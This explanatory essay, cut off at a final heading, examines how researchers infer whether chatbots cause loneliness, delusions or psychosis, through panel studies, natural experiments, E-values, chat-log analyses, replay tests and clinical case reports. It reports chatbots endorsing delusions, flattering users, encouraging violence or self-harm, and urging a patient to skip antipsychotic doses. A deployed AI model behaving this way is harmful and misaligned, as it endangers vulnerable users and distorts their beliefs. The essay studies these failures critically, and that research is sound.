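In both March and July, Rosa used the chatbot for eight hours more than Tom and was 30 points lonelier. But both of them used it for four hours more in July than in March, and both were two points less lonely. If Rosa has always been shy, her shyness may explain why she was lonelier than Tom, but not why she was less lonely in July than in March. Comparing people with themselves over time removes the influence of everything about them that stays the same.

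A panel can also show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the surveys were four months apart, and that 2,149 people answered at least one and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents said they used chatbots for social purposes such as companionship or advice about their lives.

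The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did more chatbot use predict loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| A single question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant relation |

Lonelier people turned to chatbots more on both measures, so reverse causation probably explains at least part of the correlation in single surveys. The evidence that chatbots then made people lonelier is weaker because the effect appeared on only one measure. Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, and so harder for a chatbot to change. That may be right, but a chance result on the single question would produce the same pattern. Folk and Dunn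 call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Even if chatbot use came first, it might not be the cause. Suppose a man realises in March that his marriage is failing and starts confiding in a chatbot. His wife leaves in June, and by July he is much lonelier. His chatbot use came before his loneliness, but the failing marriage caused both. Comparing him with his earlier self doesn't rule out the marriage as the cause, because it changed over the same period. Statisticians call a factor like this a *time-varying confounder*.

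Folk and Dunn asked about major life events. According to Hedrih, people who had been through a breakup felt less socially connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. A confounder has to affect both social connection and chatbot use, so breakups probably don't explain the main result. However, asking about breakups can miss people whose marriages are getting worse but haven't ended.

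*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 362.5 days later. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those still using them intensively had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues multiply these two associations to get an indirect association of −0.03 standard deviations. On a well-being scale with a standard deviation of 10, this indirect association would predict a score 0.3 points lower a year later for someone whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average. The remaining direct association was also −0.03 and was not statistically significant.

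Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots displace human company. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (a coefficient of about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association of −0.02.

But only part of this chain covers a year. The second survey measured chatbot use, time spent with people in person and well-being, so the links between them are correlations at a single time, though the analysis adjusts for earlier well-being. Someone who became depressed a month before that survey might see her friends less, use the chatbot more and feel worse, without the chatbot causing any of it. The first survey didn't ask about time spent with people in person, so we can't tell whether it had fallen.

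Another problem is that the study lost 63% of its participants, most of whom had left the recruitment platform and could no longer be contacted. At the start, those who returned had used chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, which handles the differences they measured better than any they didn't measure.

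### Comparing changes in two groups

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much users change with how much a similar group of non-users changes. In this invented example, some people install a companion app just after answering a loneliness survey in July:

| | July | The following January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who installed the app | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| People who did not | 43 | 46 | +3 |

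estimated effect = users' change − non-users' change = 6 − 3 = +3

The method compares changes in loneliness, not levels, so it doesn't matter that the users were lonelier to begin with. If winter makes everybody three points lonelier, that cancels out too. The method still depends on the *parallel-trends assumption*, which is that without the app, the users' average would have risen by the same three points as the non-users'.

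Earlier surveys can make this assumption more or less believable. Suppose that in the January before the app, the future users had averaged 44 and the others 40, and that by July the future users had risen six points and the others three. The future users were already getting lonelier faster, so the app may have had no effect.

Similar earlier trends in the two groups would be reassuring but not conclusive. If people install the app in the week a relationship ends, the groups could follow similar trends for years and then diverge that week because of the breakup.

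Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to Reddit posts. They found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about Replika. They took each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the starting date and collected everything the person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

Yuan and colleagues built three comparison groups, one from forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, one from forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and one from forums about films and cute animals. People in the third group had no starting date, so the researchers gave them dates spread over time in the same way as the Replika users' dates.

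To make the groups more alike, Yuan and colleagues compared people with similar *propensity scores*. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with certain characteristics belongs to the user group. The researchers estimated it from people's earlier Reddit activity, their vocabulary, and signs of distress in their posts. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice-assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of two other comparison groups. The largest remaining difference on any measured characteristic was 0.23 standard deviations, just below the usual limit of 0.25.

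Signs of loneliness, depression, stress and suicidal thoughts increased among Replika users relative to all three groups. The difference-in-differences estimates, apparently in percentage points of posts, ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 for loneliness and from 0.61 to 1.39 for suicidal thoughts. Replika users also wrote more about other people. Because the three comparisons agree, something peculiar to film fans or Alexa owners is less likely to explain the results.

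But the loneliness result seems to come more from changes in the comparison groups than from changes in the Replika users. Yuan and colleagues list a mean difference of 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the comparison groups. If these are changes over time, as they appear to be, the Replika users' posts hardly became lonelier, while the comparison groups' posts became less lonely. Concluding that Replika had an effect then requires assuming that its users' posts would have become less lonely by just as much without it. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by looking at smoothed graphs of the year before, which is a fairly weak test.

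The starting date is also doubtful, because people may use Replika for months before they post about it. In February 2023, Replika's developer removed the app's erotic role-play feature, which upset many users. Yuan and colleagues identified users from posts starting in January 2023, so some may have first joined a forum to complain about the removal. Their distress over the following year could have come more from losing the feature than from using the app.

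People's posts don't reliably show how they feel. Yuan and colleagues detected loneliness with a classifier that was trained on a Reddit forum for lonely people and was about 90% accurate on test posts. It might flag a post that says "I was so lonely before I found my Replika", even though the writer is describing an improvement. Joining a forum about AI companions also gives people new reasons to discuss loneliness, and a sympathetic audience may make them more open about feelings they have had for years.

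The study gives reasonable evidence that Replika users' public writing came to differ from other people's, but much weaker evidence that Replika made users lonelier or more suicidal. Yuan and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden confounders such as life events.

### When a company changes the chatbot

A *natural experiment* uses an event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to how they are doing. In late April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and began withdrawing it within days. A user's worsening delusions might lead him to chat more, but they couldn't have affected when OpenAI released the update. If people in a study at the time had become more convinced of strange beliefs after the update and less convinced after the rollback, reverse causation would be a poor explanation.

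Researchers would need measurements from before the update and a comparison group. If an update reaches every ChatGPT user at once, the comparison group could be users of other chatbots, provided their beliefs had been following a similar trend before the update. But a few days of exposure may be too short to affect many people, and the result would apply only to the difference between two versions of GPT-4o.

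Researchers also need to know when the chatbot changed. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's records and couldn't tell whether the company had altered its models during their study. If a company releases an update to some users before others, its records could allow a much better comparison between the two groups, especially if it chooses who gets the update first at random.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash. Many of those users had treated it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and they called its successors cold and robotic. OpenAI brought the model back in response to users' distress, so the timing of its return depended partly on how they felt.

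OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its plans on 29 January, so some users could have become distressed before they lost access. By then, many people had moved to newer models, and those who stayed with GPT-4o were probably unusually attached to it. A study of them could show how the retirement affected devoted users, but not how GPT-4o had affected its users as a whole.

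De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used a company's decision in this way in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), which studied the removal of the app's erotic role-play feature. They found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn it. Yuan and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that losing an AI companion matters psychologically.

However, distress after a loss doesn't show that the companion had been helping. Suppose a user has a loneliness score of 50 with her companion and would have scored 50 if she had never installed it. The company shuts it down, and she misses it so much that her score rises to 58. The companion had made no difference to her loneliness until it disappeared, but someone who compares the two scores might conclude that it had been reducing her loneliness by eight points. A harmful companion could also be painful to lose.

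Giving up a chatbot by choice may affect people quite differently from losing one involuntarily. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. This is compatible with the reports of grief over GPT-4o or Replika, because the participants had agreed to stop in exchange for payment, knew they could start again, and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. People who couldn't bear to part with a companion chatbot would have been very unlikely to sign up.

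### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

None of these designs removes every possible confounder, but researchers can calculate how strong a hidden one would have to be to explain a result. In the invented survey above, heavy users were twice as likely as other people to have symptoms, a *risk ratio* of 2. Suppose a confounder is *a* times as common among heavy users as among others, and makes symptoms *b* times as likely. The most it can multiply the risk ratio by is:

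a × b / (a + b − 1)

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the *E-value* in 2017 as a summary of this calculation. It assumes that both associations are equally strong and asks how strong they must be to produce the whole risk ratio, RR. Setting a and b both equal to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To account for the whole risk ratio, a hidden confounder would have to be about 3.4 times as common among heavy users and make symptoms about 3.4 times as likely. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger. In the invented survey, isolation was three times as common among heavy users and made symptoms six times as likely. Isolation alone could therefore produce a risk ratio of up to 3 × 6 / (3 + 6 − 1) = 2.25, which is enough to account for the risk ratio of 2.

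In Buck and Maheux's data, for example, 53 of the 113 people who used AI several times a day were at elevated risk of psychosis (46.9%), compared with 188 of the 732 who used it less often (25.7%). The risk ratio is 1.83 and the E-value is about 3.1. At the lower end of the 95% interval, they are about 1.45 and 2.3.

Whether that is a lot depends on which confounders are plausible. A small difference in age or income probably couldn't explain the result, but severe isolation or sleeplessness might, as could several weaker confounders combined. If researchers have already adjusted for some confounders, a hidden one would need associations this strong even after that adjustment. Smaller effects are easier to explain away. For a risk ratio of 1.1, the E-value is only 1.4, so a fairly weak hidden confounder could explain associations as small as those among Character.AI users.

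The same calculation works for panel studies and hospital records, but it addresses only confounding. A large E-value does not rule out errors from a biased questionnaire, the loss of most participants, or reverse causation. If psychotic symptoms had led young people to use AI several times a day, that effect could have produced the whole risk ratio of 1.83 without any confounder.

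## Users' own explanations and conversation transcripts

A family can't tell from averages across thousands of users what happened to one person. Most families ask the user for an explanation, and some also read the chats. The user can describe how she felt before and after using the chatbot, and a transcript preserves exactly what she and the chatbot wrote. Both are useful evidence about the order of events, but they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

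### What people can report about themselves

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often misreport what influenced them. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by picking a cause that seems plausible.

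Chatbots now seem a very plausible cause of psychological change, so users may credit or blame them wrongly. For example, someone who has read about AI companions for lonely people may credit hers with an improvement that had another cause, and someone who has read about "AI psychosis" may blame ChatGPT for a breakdown that began before he started using it.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended self-reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report accurately on thoughts they are attending to, especially at the time or soon after, and that reports get worse when researchers ask for reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had also accepted that people know much about what they think and feel. A shopper can reliably report that she looked at the seams first and then chose the last pair, even if she is wrong about why.

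The woman in the running example is therefore more reliable about the order of events than about their cause. She might recall that she first felt less lonely after a neighbour invited her to dinner, in a week when she hardly opened the chatbot. That would be evidence against the chatbot being the cause, even if she credits it. A diary from the time would be more reliable than her memory. She could also be right about the cause, since some influences are easier to notice than others. Few shoppers would suspect that an item's position affects their choice, but someone whom a chatbot talked out of resigning may well have noticed which argument changed her mind.

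The best-known testimony in favour of companion chatbots comes from *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of the students, about 3%, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. A student can know that her suicidal thoughts stopped after she opened Replika, but it is harder for her to know whether Replika stopped them, because such thoughts can rise and fall within hours. The survey also could not reach anyone who had died, so it could have counted people Replika saved while missing those who died by suicide despite using it.

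This early result about an older chatbot is a good reason to study the question further, and later work has not settled it. Yuan and colleagues found that signs of suicidal thoughts increased in Replika users' Reddit posts relative to other people's, though hidden confounders could explain that. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. Those users had all come to harm and mostly used ChatGPT, so the percentages don't apply to Maples and colleagues' students. But they make it plausible that a chatbot could help some suicidal users and endanger others.

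Users also disagree about the cause when a companion changes. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, collected 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit forums about relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500, one in ten discussed the end or serious disruption of a companion. They found that users' reactions depended partly on the "perceived locus of change", meaning where users think the change came from. For example, someone whose companion turns cold might blame the company for an update, the companion for losing interest, or herself for something she typed.

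We can sometimes check a user's explanation. Replika users who called their companions "lobotomized" in February 2023 were right that the company had altered them, because it had just removed a feature. But the update may not explain everything a user felt that month. One man quoted in the study uninstalled a role-play app because it was taking up more and more of his time, and felt empty afterwards. He knew he had ended the relationship himself, but that doesn't tell us how much of the emptiness predated the app.

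Poonsiriwong and colleagues report more closure among users who ended the relationship themselves, while those who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it. The researchers write that such attributions "systematically determine" how people respond, but the posts show only a correlation. People who chose to leave may already have been less attached.

### What a transcript can establish

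Suppose a man asks a chatbot on Monday why his phone battery drains so quickly. The chatbot suggests an ageing battery, a faulty app or spyware. He asks who would want to spy on him, and it replies that a colleague might be after the designs he has mentioned. He writes that this explains a lot, and the chatbot praises his instincts. On Thursday he sends the colleague a threatening email containing two sentences from the chat.

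The transcript shows that the chatbot mentioned spyware and the colleague before he did, and that it endorsed the suspicion instead of challenging it. The email also matches the chatbot's words so closely that he almost certainly copied them. These facts are valuable, and he might have misremembered any of them.

But there are at least two ways to read the exchange. In one, he had never suspected anybody before Monday, and the chatbot introduced the belief. In the other, he had been telling his sister for a month that this colleague was watching him, and he asked about the battery because he was looking for proof. The chatbot then echoed a belief that he already held, without knowing it. Here are invented figures for how certain he is by Thursday that his colleague is spying on him, from 0 to 100:

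| | The chatbot introduced the belief | The chatbot echoed the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty before the chat | 0 | 65 |
| Certainty on Thursday | 80 | 80 |
| Certainty on Thursday without the chatbot | 5 | 70 |
| Effect of the chatbot | +75 | +10 |

To tell which reading is right, a researcher would need evidence beyond the order of messages within one conversation, such as earlier chats, his search history or his texts to his sister.

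The table covers only his suspicion of this colleague, and the chatbot could have affected other outcomes differently. If he was in the early stages of psychosis, he might have come to see someone else as an enemy by Thursday even without the chatbot. If the chatbot only echoed him, it might still have led him to threaten a colleague whom he might otherwise have suspected quietly for years. The copied sentences show that the chatbot affected the wording of the email, but not whether he would have sent one without it.

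Transcripts leave out most of a person's life. Messages at four in the morning suggest that a user was awake, but he may also have been awake when he sent none. One participant in the Stanford-led chat-log study discussed the hallucinogen DMT at length, but a conversation about a drug is poor evidence of whether or when someone took it. A user may never mention that his sister begged him to see a doctor, or that a friend shared his suspicions. He may also use a second chatbot or delete some conversations. Relatives, doctors and pharmacy records can fill some of these gaps.

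People also don't always believe what they type. The man might have been joking, writing fiction, or testing whether the chatbot would agree with him. A user's purpose can also change over time. One participant in the chat-log study began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

### Counting the users who blame the chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has searched transcripts for harmful influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for signs that Claude might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call these three outcomes forms of *disempowerment*. Language models read and rated the conversations to protect users' privacy.

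Most of the ratings concern potential. A conversation has severe "reality distortion potential" if, for instance, Claude confirms a delusional belief, even if the user ignores it. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this rating. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

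The study also counted *actualised* disempowerment, where the user's own messages show that it occurred. It found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actions in 0.018%, and of value judgements in none. For actions, the rules require explicit evidence that the user acted because of something Claude wrote, and that she regrets it or recognises that it wasn't her own judgement. A user meets the causal part of the test if she writes that she sent Claude's email and it backfired, but not if she writes only that she made a terrible decision last week.

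This sensibly keeps the classifier from attributing to Claude every misfortune that users mention. But it also means the classifier finds users' own attributions, which have all the weaknesses of testimony. It misses users who act on bad advice and never return to the conversation, and those who never realise the advice was bad. The man who threatened his colleague would not count as a case of distorted action if he was still proud of his email. Because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, they would also miss a user who complained in a new chat.

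The rule can also wrongly include people. A woman who has been planning for a month to leave her partner might ask Claude to draft the message, send it, regret it, and write that Claude talked her into it. She would meet the rule, but she might have sent a similar message that evening without any help. In the UK trial of GPT-4o, most people in the control group also said they had followed the model's advice, but such reports don't show what they would have done without it.

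The rule for false beliefs is looser. It requires only that the false belief be related to the conversation, not that the user regret it. One of its examples of a message that should count is "This confirms what I always suspected was real". A user who writes this is saying that he already held the belief. Claude may have made him more certain of it, or he may have been in a state where everything seemed like confirmation.

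Sharma and colleagues say their estimates are probably a lower bound on actualised disempowerment. If they mean harm that Claude caused, the data don't support that claim, because the classifier could overcount or undercount such cases. Suppose it finds 100 people who blame Claude for an action, but 60 of them would have acted the same way anyway. If it also misses 20 people whom Claude did influence, the true number is 60, fewer than it counted. If it misses 500, the true number is 540. We can't tell from the transcripts which figure is closer to the truth.

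Asking users whether they are satisfied won't find the missing cases, because people who have come to believe something false with a chatbot's help are often grateful for it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with actualised distortion of beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations with actualised distortion of actions got a much lower share, as expected, since the definition usually involves regret.

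### Chat logs from people who became deluded

A Stanford-led team has studied far fewer people in much more detail. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their relatives. Many came from a support group. The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots wrote, and had a language model apply them to every message.

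Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' definition, which includes summarising what the user had written. Users wrote 82 messages about violence towards others. The chatbots discouraged violence after 16.7% of these messages and encouraged it after 33.3%, though the figure for encouragement is 17% elsewhere in the paper.

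The logs are strong evidence that chatbots sometimes endorse delusions and encourage dangerous plans. They can't show whether sycophancy makes delusions more likely, because the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. People who chatted as much and stayed well may have had chatbots that flattered them just as often.

The study also found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation might be more likely to become romantic. The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlations.

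Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same logs to ask who was influencing whom. They set out to test an alternative explanation in which the chatbot merely echoes the user, whose delusion would have developed in much the same way regardless of its replies. Their model predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages that came before it. For the user's messages, it is roughly:

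log-odds of a delusional message = user's baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusions + influence of the user's own earlier delusions

A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Each delusional message adds to the influence, which then fades at a rate estimated from the data. The influence builds up if new delusional messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded.

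The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influenced users less strongly but for longer. The largest influence, on average, was the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written.

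The test for influence uses *Granger causality*. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if including its past improves predictions of the other's future based on the other's past alone. Mehta and colleagues say that this is necessary but not sufficient for causal influence. For example, a man who is becoming manic might drop hints that the classifier doesn't recognise as delusional. The chatbot responds by spelling out the delusion, and he then states it himself. The chatbot's message predicts his next one, but his mania may have produced both.

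Classification errors could create the same illusion. The classifier missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters judged delusional. Suppose a chatbot only repeats what a man tells it. If the classifier misses his first delusional message but catches the chatbot's echo, the chatbot will appear to have introduced the idea. Mehta and colleagues note that their model does not account for errors in the labels.

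Their results are therefore some evidence that these chatbots were not only echoing their users. The results don't show how much less deluded any of the 19 people would have been with a different chatbot or with none. Mehta and colleagues rule out a randomised experiment as unethical.

### Giving the same conversation to another chatbot

In a *replay test*, researchers give a chatbot part of a past conversation, either one it took part in or one a user had with a different chatbot, and see how it replies. A chatbot's replies to the same message vary, so it helps to run each test several times. There is no equivalent test for the user, because researchers can't observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

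The simplest version uses single messages, as in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, JAMA Psychiatry, 2026). *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the evidence that models respond less appropriately to delusions than to other clinical problems, even with no earlier conversation. Delusions associated with chatbots usually develop over long conversations, so Nicholls and colleagues also tested how earlier conversation affects models' responses.

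One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a long conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models the same set of messages from Lee after none of this conversation, after its first 50 turns, or after all 116. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting or elaborating the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help:

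| Model (newer ones have since replaced all five) | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew. Since every model received the same words, we can attribute these differences to the models and the length of the history. The team collected only one reply per combination, but replies were largely consistent in the two cases where they collected five more.

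Nicholls and colleagues conclude that when chatbots reinforce delusions, it is a preventable failure. Their results support this if it means that developers can build chatbots that don't endorse delusions. The results don't show whether this would prevent delusions, because Lee was a fictional character and no one in the study became more or less deluded.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They gave newer models excerpts of up to 20 messages and scored each reply. In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the replies tested for delusional behaviour showed it, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The newer model seems to have cut the rate by about 71 percentage points.

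However, when the researchers gave the same excerpts to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its figure was only 50.3%. They had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so regression to the mean would make almost any second attempt look better. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies with GPT-4o's new ones is fairer, and gives a difference of about 35 points. This is still large, but it is half the difference found by comparing GPT-5.4's replies with the original transcripts.

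When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts. Short tests may underestimate how badly a chatbot behaves in the long conversations that worry people most.

Even a long replay may not reproduce what a user would have seen. Researchers usually send messages directly to a model, but most people use an app, which may add hidden instructions or memories of earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares these two kinds of access because tests almost never use the apps. A company can also change a model without announcing it.

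A deeper limitation is that the user's side of the conversation is fixed. Moore and colleagues never feed a new reply back into the conversation, so the next test continues from what the original chatbot wrote. If the chat about the phone battery were replayed with a model that calls spyware very unlikely, the man's next message would still ask who would want to spy on him. After a different reply, he might have replaced his battery and forgotten about it, argued, or switched to a chatbot that agreed with him. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so we can't assume that a safer reply would have changed his mind.

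Some researchers use simulated users, who can respond to whatever the chatbot writes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) pairs simulated conversations involving delusions with similar ones that don't. The models detected distress equally well in both, but differed in whether they acted on it. However, researchers or a language model must decide how a simulated user reacts. If he recovers whenever a chatbot challenges him, that may only be because someone assumed he would. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), which tested 15 models, criticizes Nicholls and colleagues for a version of this problem, because the researcher playing Lee adapted his messages to the chatbot's replies.

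## Clinical judgement about a single patient

A psychiatrist can learn much about a psychotic patient that isn't in his chat transcripts. She can examine him, order blood and urine tests, ask his family what he was like a month ago, and watch what happens when his treatment changes. If he fell ill while using a chatbot, this helps her judge whether the chatbot contributed. She still can't observe how he would have been without it, so she can only form an opinion, with more or less confidence.

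### From a sequence of events to an opinion

The clinician first has to establish when the patient's illness began, because a chatbot can't have caused symptoms that began before he used it. His family may have noticed symptoms weeks before the first strange message in the chat. She also needs to know when he began using the chatbot heavily, and what he used it for. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* suggests topics for this part of the interview, including the patient's reasons for using AI, his attachment to it and its effect on his daily functioning.

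The timing of chatbot use can rule it out as the cause of a patient's illness but leave open whether it slowed recovery. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. He seems to have started spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah only after that, so this heavy use can't explain why he became psychotic. But Noah repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses, and after six weeks he had improved little. The chatbot may therefore have slowed his recovery.

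The psychiatrist then lists other possible causes, such as drugs, infection, lost sleep or a mood disorder, and checks each one against the history and test results. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a mild fever and a fast heartbeat, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages on her phone, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers.

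Fever and confusion can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, so doctors admitted the patient to a children's ward and investigated extensively. They found no underlying physical disease, though she probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment. She became depressed about two months after she first came to hospital, and her final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder, which causes episodes of both mania and depression.

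That diagnosis and a family history of mood disorders make it more likely that she would have become manic at some point without a chatbot, but they don't show whether it would have happened at 13. The diagnosis is compatible with Aquilina's view that the chatbot may have triggered or prolonged the illness in combination with other risk factors.

Her lost sleep is harder to classify. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. If the chats kept her awake and sleeplessness set off the mania, then the chatbot caused the mania through sleep loss, and the two are not competing explanations. If the mania kept her awake and she chatted to fill the hours, the chatbot may have had no effect. Knowing whether she slept on nights without her phone would help distinguish these possibilities. Noah's patient raises the same issue, because his missed doses could look like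 an alternative explanation for his poor progress even though the chatbot had encouraged him to miss them.

Sometimes another cause is much more plausible than the chatbot. The man described by Shah and Morrin had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for a total of about five hours over six nights. His blood tests were normal. Doctors didn't scan his brain, because he had no neurological signs and the drugs could explain his condition. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

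The evidence about his treatment is firmer. When doctors in the emergency department prescribed an antipsychotic, he refused it and cited the chatbot's advice. Many manic patients refuse medication without such advice, so he might have refused it anyway. A careful opinion might be that the drugs he had taken probably triggered the episode, that the chatbot may well have contributed to his refusal, and that nobody can tell whether the chatbot prolonged the episode.

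### A patient who fell ill twice

A recurrence of symptoms can seem to show that a chatbot caused them. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, who had never been psychotic. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

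She spent another sleepless night pressing it for information. GPT-4o warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared within a week and returned three months later. Here is what changed in between:

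| | First episode | In hospital | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Immersive use of GPT-4o | Apparently stopped | Extensive use again, now of GPT-5 |
| Sleep | Lost while on call, then while chatting | Sedative at night when needed | Lost during air travel |
| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |

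All five rows follow the same pattern, so any of these changes, or several together, could have brought back the delusions. Two episodes are far too few to separate them. Taken alone, the first row looks like a textbook case of *withdrawal and re-exposure*, in which doctors stop a suspected cause to see whether the effect fades, then resume it to see whether it returns. Augustin and colleagues summarise the case this way, as a relapse when she went back to the chatbot after stopping her antipsychotic.

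Some details make it less likely that the chatbot caused the relapse. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. She had also been using it for some time before the period of poor sleep that preceded the relapse. The chatbot also does not appear to have led her to stop the antipsychotic, as Noah might have done. The report's abstract says that she stopped it, but the full account says that her outpatient psychiatrist did.

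The first episode gives better evidence that the chatbot played a part. After reading the logs, Pierre and colleagues conclude that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role in the formation of her delusions". That is a reasonable claim about how she came to believe she could reach her brother. It is much less certain that she would have stayed well without the chatbot, because she was sleepless and taking a stimulant. Her question about her brother may also have been the first sign of illness.

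### Scoring a suspected cause

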